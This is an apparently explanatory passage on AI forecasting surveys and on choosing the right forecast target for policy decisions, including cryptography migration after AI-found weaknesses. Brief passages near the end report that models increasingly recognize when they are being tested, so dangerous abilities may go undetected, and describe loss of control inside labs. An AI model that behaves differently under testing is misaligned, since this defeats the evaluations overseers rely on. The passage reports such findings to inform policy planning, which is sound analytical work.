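Even the last answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalizes the squared error, so her best answer is the average, 21.5%. If it penalized the absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 15%.

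An analyst could work backwards from the share to her probability, but only by knowing what she expects of the panel in each case. If x is the share she predicts overall, and she expects a share of a with rapid progress and b without it, her probability of rapid progress is

p = (x − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a forecaster predicts that 23% of the panel will say an outcome has occurred. If she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, her probability for the outcome is 23%. If she expects 80% of panelists to say it occurred when it did, and 15% to say so when it didn't, her probability is about 12%. If she expects those shares to be 60% and 20%, it is 7.5%. LEAP didn't ask forecasters for either share.

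The institute corrected the report in three places. The passage now states that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The description now matches the question, but many respondents may have misread the question too, and the correction can't fix their answers. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had answered as if it asked for his own probability.

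The institute had two reasons for its odd wording. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the researchers can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Karger also argued that it is useful to learn what a stubborn expert thinks his colleagues will say. Both reasons are good, but the institute could still have asked the simple question. A survey could ask for each person's own probability first and then for their forecast of the panel's vote, and score only the second answer. The institute fairly pointed out that this was one question of 18 and that the main findings didn't depend on it, but it was the question readers were most likely to quote.

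Respondents in the economists' study also had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, so the 14% for rapid progress may not reflect their own beliefs. The growth forecast barely depends on this figure. If the true figure were 7%, with the difference going to the slow scenario, the weighted total would fall from 2.5% to 2.4%. But anyone quoting 14% as the chance of rapid progress could be off by a factor of two.

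### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations for AI progress with those of the US public. According to a Korean summary of the results, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online, and an internal poll reached 1,334 employees from every department. Half of the adults answered about 2027, while the other half and all the employees answered about 2030. The survey had separate questions about ability, adoption, how independently AI works, time saved and how easily people who lose their jobs find new ones. The ability questions were about when AI could match a skilled expert at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, whether or not companies would use it.

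Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report large differences:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

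On average, employed adults expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, and staff expected 75%. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Suppose that in each group, every extra 10 percentage points of one's own work goes with half a point more unemployment. The difference between 28% and 75% alone would then lead staff to expect about 2.4 points more unemployment. The researchers concluded that the two groups probably differ in their experience of what AI can do, rather than in their theories of the labor market.

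Staff have unusual experience. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone who works like that has good reason to expect large time savings, but may overestimate how easily a hospital or a bakery could do the same.

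The link between people's answers about their own jobs and about unemployment is weaker evidence than a conditional forecast, because it compares different people. Gloomy respondents may give higher answers to both questions than cheerful ones, without thinking that AI's ability to do their work would raise unemployment. To rule this out, the survey would have to ask each person what unemployment would be if AI could do 30% of their work, and again for 75%. The answers could also show whether staff members would worry as little about unemployment as the average adult does if they expected as little from AI.

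This survey and the economists' study may both be accurate for the people they surveyed, even though the first seems to support Cunningham and the second seems to contradict him. Economists differ fairly little about how likely rapid progress is (half of them give it a probability between 6.7% and 20%), so their beliefs about ability can't produce much disagreement about growth. Anthropic's staff and the public are much further apart on ability, so it can explain more of their disagreement.

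The growth figures from the two studies can't be compared directly. The Korean summary reports that the median adult's answers imply GDP growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's 17.1%, with beliefs about time savings contributing most to the difference. Anthropic calculated these figures by putting respondents' answers into its own economic model, rather than asking them to forecast growth. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for a growth forecast directly, the median was 2.4% a year for 2025 to 2029, and 3.5% even with rapid progress. Some of the gap between the studies comes from comparing a single year with a five-year average. Most of it probably arises because the model's growth estimates rise more with time savings than people's own growth forecasts do.

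### Where the scenarios fall short

Each scenario in the economists' study combines five areas: research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics. Suppose two economists agree that excellent office software would add one percentage point to growth and excellent robots another two. One takes the "rapid" scenario to include both, while the other assumes that the robots will lag behind. Their forecasts for that scenario then differ by two points, and Karger and colleagues would count this as disagreement about economics, although the two economists disagree only about robots. The researchers acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster software and slower robots.

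Separating the areas completely isn't practical, because three levels in each of five areas make 243 combinations and the survey already took a working day. Splitting the scenarios into only office work and physical work would need nine combinations, and would address the difference respondents brought up most.

The parts of a bundled scenario can also come true at different times. The best AI agent already passes 41% of the mixed freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI may therefore be able to do half of all day-long software jobs, as the slow scenario describes, years before 2030 and before household robots can load a dishwasher. Someone taking the survey today has to decide which part of the description to judge by.

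Respondents may also struggle to forecast under conditions they find implausible. An economist who gives rapid progress a 5% chance may instead imagine a milder scenario and forecast for that. The survey's interface also displayed historical data prominently, which could have pulled forecasts towards past values. For 11% to 21% of the economists, depending on the question, the forecasts with and without rapid progress implied an impossible spread for the remaining scenarios, and the researchers left these answers out of their breakdown. The proportion was higher among the public. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, there is also an 86% chance that nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assume it.

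As with the paired questions about accountants' jobs, the difference between two scenarios doesn't isolate AI's effect. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their employment estimate.

The dates are a more serious limitation for studying the deployment lag. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029 and the first participation forecast is for the beginning of 2030. If machines surpassed people only in the autumn of 2030, this might have almost no effect on either forecast, however quickly companies then adopted the machines.

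The next outcomes are for around 2050, but the scenarios don't specify how AI develops after 2030. If one economist expects progress to stop then and another expects it to continue, they would give different forecasts for 2050, and the analysis would again treat this as disagreement about effects. This may be one reason that kind of disagreement grows from 11.6% to 39.7% of the variance for labor-force participation.

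Researchers could measure the lag better by holding machine ability constant and varying the outcome date. They could ask respondents to assume that machines reach a stated level in January 2030 and never improve, and then ask what share of working hours machines will have taken over by January 2031, 2035 and 2040. A second group could answer the same question but assume that progress continues after 2030. The first group's answers would estimate how long people take to use what already exists, and the difference between the groups would indicate how much of the later use depends on better machines.

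## Choosing the target that fits the decision

A survey that asks about ability and use separately produces several dates, and a planner has to choose among them. She needs a date for ability if a machine could do harm the first time it succeeds, and a date for use if nothing changes until employers hand over the work.

### Decisions and their targets

| Decision | Date it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
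| Restrict a model that could help someone make a pathogen | First success by any system | A single misuse can be a disaster |
| Replace encryption that AI might break | First success by any system | An attacker needs to succeed only once |
| Supervise AI agents that do AI research | Heavy use inside one developer | The developer could lose control before selling anything |
| Buy bookkeeping software | A reliable product that is cheaper for a company of the buyer's size | Nobody else's savings matter to the buyer |
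| Expand unemployment insurance | Job losses across the economy | People claim benefits when they lose work, not when a machine could do it |
| Replace payroll taxes | Machines' share of paid work | Revenue falls when employers pay less in wages |
| Plan retraining | Use in each occupation and region | Workers need to know which jobs will still be hiring |
| Write licensing, liability or procurement rules | Use with the rule and without it | The rule itself changes the date |

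A hacking program that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may be all an attacker needs, because he can see which attempt worked, whereas a bookkeeping program that gets one set of books in a hundred right is useless. If the hacking attempts are independent, 300 of them give about a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker may also pay far more than a human hacker would charge, so a milestone that requires machines to be cheaper than people could come too late to serve as a warning.

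For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organization RAND, advises governments to base security measures on demonstrated abilities and to test models before their release. It adds that practical obstacles help determine whether a new ability favors attackers or defenders. A security planner can therefore use the forecast date of an ability to estimate when harm could begin, but the harm may come later or not at all.

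The use of AI inside a single laboratory could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. The RAND review describes how AI might speed up AI research inside a company before the wider economy has changed much. National adoption figures wouldn't reveal this. If the leading developers employed 20,000 people and machines took over all of their work, that would be about 0.01% of employment in a country with 160 million workers. The review suggests a more useful warning sign, which is AI systems doing more than half of AI research.

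Unemployment insurance, taxation and retraining depend on what employers do across the economy. The review recommends that governments adjust these policies as they observe changes in jobs, wages and productivity. It also warns that legislatures and agencies need years to create retraining programs or benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. A government therefore needs to use rising AI ability to decide when to build the programs and actual job losses to decide when to spend the money.

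Governments should measure these effects rather than rely on what users report. The review cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but people may still misjudge how much time the tools save.

### Weak encryption, found before release

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before the researchers found them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret.

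No customer had access to these models, so adoption was zero. An attacker who made the discovery first could still have used it. A single success in a test, the lowest rung of the bookkeeping ladder, was enough to require a response from governments. Secrecy gives defenders some time, but two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that another developer with similar models could as well.

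Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption.

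The remedy is also slow to deploy. Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, already exists, and the weaknesses don't affect the US standards for it. But organizations still have to find and replace every use of the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's target is 2029 and that an executive order moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030.

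From 1 January 2027, buyers of new equipment for US national security systems must choose quantum-resistant encryption. A rule for new purchases changes the equipment in use slowly unless buyers replace old devices early. Without early replacement, a device bought in December 2026 that lasts ten years will stay in service until the end of 2036. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

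The joint statement contradicts Otto's link between the NSA's advice and recent Anthropic papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The government was referring to other discoveries by the companies, unrelated to those papers. For anyone planning a switch, a weakness in the old methods is a reason to move faster, while a serious weakness in the new ones would mean switching again. Anthropic reported no practical break of the new standards but is somewhat less confident in them over the long run. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in the standards. A careful operator would therefore switch now and choose systems whose encryption is easy to replace.

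NIST advises organizations to start with their most critical and high-risk systems. Otto reports that Britain's cybersecurity chief, Richard Horne, recommends a "measured approach" for most users. A hospital has far more to lose from a late switch than a bakery facing the same new ability.

### How early to act

DiMolfetta reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. They can store the messages and decrypt them once they have the means, so the switch has to be complete well before that date:

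latest start = year attackers can break the encryption − years the data must stay secret − years the switch takes.

Suppose a hospital expects attackers to be able to break its current encryption in 2040. Its records must stay secret for ten years and switching to new encryption takes four, so the hospital has to start by 2026. If it waits until 2030, it will still be sending records with the old encryption in 2033, and attackers could read those in 2040, three years too soon.

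If the hospital's median date is 2040, attackers have an even chance of getting there earlier. A hospital that accepts only a 10% risk should use the year in which its forecast reaches 10%. If that year is 2033, it needed to start by 2019. It has missed that date and can now only limit the damage, by protecting its most sensitive records first.

The acceptable risk depends on the costs. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it pays when the probability of the event, p, satisfies

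p > C / L.

A program that costs $2 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss breaks even when the probability of that loss is 2%. The planner therefore needs the year in which her cumulative distribution reaches 2%, which may be decades before the median.

This reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough, as the RAND review points out. Premature rules also do harm that is hard to measure, such as companies that never start and defensive tools that nobody builds. C should include an estimate of that harm, and L should include only the part of the loss that the program would prevent.

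### Rules that change the date

A licensing board's decisions affect when a technology is deployed, so the board can't treat a forecast deployment date as fixed. Suppose forecasters expect machines to do most company audits by 2045, and the board concludes that it has nineteen years to write rules. If the forecasters assumed that a human accountant must sign every audit, and the board drops that requirement next year, the 2045 date no longer applies.

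The board should ask for one forecast of majority use with the requirement and another without it. If the forecast dates are 2045 and 2034, the requirement delays majority use by eleven years, and the board can weigh that delay against the errors that human auditors would catch. The requirement might barely change the date when machines become able to do an audit, so a forecast of ability alone would miss most of the delay.

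The RAND review recommends conditional forecasts for the same reason. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether her policy would change that chance.

Liability rules can lengthen or shorten the lag between feasibility and deployment. If an accounting firm has to pay for every mistake its software makes, it may wait until the software is nearly perfect. If the vendor has to pay, the firm may buy sooner, but the vendor may release the product later. Procurement rules can speed up deployment directly. For example, the requirement for new encryption in national security purchases creates customers for the new products without improving the technology.

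### What two policy reports advise

The RAND review separates three stages: an ability exists, people use it widely, and society changes measurably. It notes that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

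The review leaves the length of the lag open. It cites the slow electrification of American factories but cautions against assuming the same delay for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet and capable AI might help with its own adoption. The review also argues that current data probably can't settle the question, since both fast and slow transitions would show rapid uptake and little economic effect early on.

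It therefore advises governments to prepare for several scenarios and to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive. This is sensible advice for a government that can't wait for forecasters to agree, though the warning signs are only useful if someone has the authority to act on them.

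The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes AI adoption as rapid but highly uneven across regions. Over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A forecast of a single global adoption date would be of little use to a labor ministry in either group of countries.

Their report describes an "evidence dilemma" but makes no specific policy recommendations. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is less severe for decisions that depend on how much AI is actually used. Job losses, for example, usually build up over months or years, so a government can adjust benefits as they happen. The dilemma is more severe for dangerous abilities, because the first clear evidence of one may be an attack.

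One response is an "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a stated ability. These safeguards depend on testing, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A government that relies on such commitments should plan for the possibility that a model may have the ability some time before tests detect it.

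### When readers see only one date

Most readers learn the survey's dates secondhand. Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 answers, checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey paper. Seven reported the date for all tasks (HLMI), the date for all occupations (FAOL), or both.

| What the article reported | Articles |
|---|---|
| HLMI only | 6 |
| HLMI and FAOL | 1 |
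| FAOL only | 0 |
| Other survey results | 2 |
| No numbers from the survey | 11 |

All six authors or teams who gave a single date chose the one for HLMI, which would happen only once in 64 times if each had tossed a coin. They came from the top search results, which aren't a random sample, but the preference is probably real. Giving only the HLMI date makes the survey's forecast look more certain than it is, because readers see 2047 without learning that a very similar question produced 2116.

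Giving only the HLMI forecast isn't always a mistake. One of the six articles is about catastrophic risk, which depends on what AI is able to do. Two others are economics papers, one of them on extinction risk and interest rates. Interest rates can rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they then have less reason to save. An economist studying that effect needs to know when widespread use of AI will raise incomes, and to study the effect of extinction risk, she needs to know when AI will have dangerous abilities. The HLMI forecast doesn't give either date.

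The RAND review reports both dates, but its summary misreads the FAOL date as a forecast of deployment. On that reading, machines could do every task in 2047 and would finish taking over the work 69 years later. The review's methods chapter instead attributes the gap to how the questions were framed. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors list "conflated distinct concepts" among the errors they had to correct in the drafts, but they seem to have missed this instance.

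To see what the misreading can do, suppose a finance ministry wants to replace payroll taxes before machines take over all paid work, and the reform takes ten years. If the ministry accepts 2116 as the deployment date, it can start in 2106. A better method adds a separate lag to a date for ability. The review's example of the researcher and the economist has a gap of 15 years, so the table uses that figure as an illustration, not an estimate:

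| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, ability only | 2027 | 2047 |
| HLMI plus 15 years | 2042 | 2062 |
| FAOL, ability only | 2037 | 2116 |
| FAOL plus 15 years | 2052 | 2131 |

Based on the HLMI forecast, which concerns tasks, the ministry would need to begin by 2052 to have even odds of finishing in time, or by 2032 if it accepts only a 10% risk of being late. Based on the FAOL forecast, which concerns occupations, those dates are 2121 and 2042. The choice of forecast shifts the start date by 69 years at even odds but by only 10 years at a 10% risk, so a cautious ministry can plan without first settling what the gap between the forecasts means.

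Even 2032 may be too late for this purpose. All four rows concern machines taking over every task or every occupation, but payroll taxes would shrink badly once machines did a third of the work. The ministry needs a forecast of machines' share of paid work, which neither survey question provides.

An official who mistakes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates for a deployment lag might also conclude that experts now expect much faster adoption. The gap shrank from 104 years in the 2022 round to 69 in the 2023 round, but the survey asked researchers only what machines could do.

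The review's advice on jobs still holds despite the mistake because it bases policy on observed effects, not on either date. A reader who takes only the two dates from the summary could be misled.

### Danger before either milestone

A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey argues that AI could kill everyone before anyone observes HLMI or FAOL, so forecasts of these milestones are of little use for judging how close that danger is.

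AI can become dangerous before it can do every task. A system doesn't need to wire a house or fold laundry to design a pathogen, and the RAND review also says that dangerous abilities may come before AGI, however AGI is defined. The weaknesses in cryptography were discovered while the best agents were still failing more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Anyone who had waited until AI could do every task before preparing for AI attacks on encryption would have started too late.

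The HLMI date even excludes the commenter's scenario, because it assumes that science continues without major disruption.

The claim that the milestones indicate little about danger is harder to judge, because faster general progress should bring both broad and dangerous abilities sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the forecast dates for most narrow tasks moved earlier along with the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But some moved much further than others, so a security planner would learn more from a forecast of the specific ability she fears, such as breaking a particular encryption method.

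Economic planners need a broad target. A government deciding how to pay for pensions in 2060 needs to know whether machines will be able to do nearly all paid work or only some of it, and a forecast about pathogens won't help. The government can account for the commenter's concern by estimating the two risks separately. If it gives a 5% chance to a catastrophe that ends ordinary economic life before machines take over most work, its probability that machines ever take over most work can't exceed 95%. The pension plan still has to work in the futures where that catastrophe doesn't happen.

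### Reporting a forecast

For readers who want a single sentence, Adamczewski suggests reporting that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. The word "feasible" identifies the target, and the range discourages readers from remembering a single year. The sentence still leaves out that the range covers only a 60% chance and combines the answers about tasks and occupations. A fuller report needs five items, shown here for the 2023 HLMI forecast:

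| Item | What to write |
|---|---|
| Target | Machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them |
| Threshold | Every task, without human help, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Format | 50% by 2040 among people who named years, by 2057 among people who gave probabilities, and by 2047 combined |
| Spread | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110 on average; individual answers for 2063 mostly between 10% and 95% |
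| Conditions | Asked in October 2023, assuming no major disruption to science and ignoring any advantage of being human |
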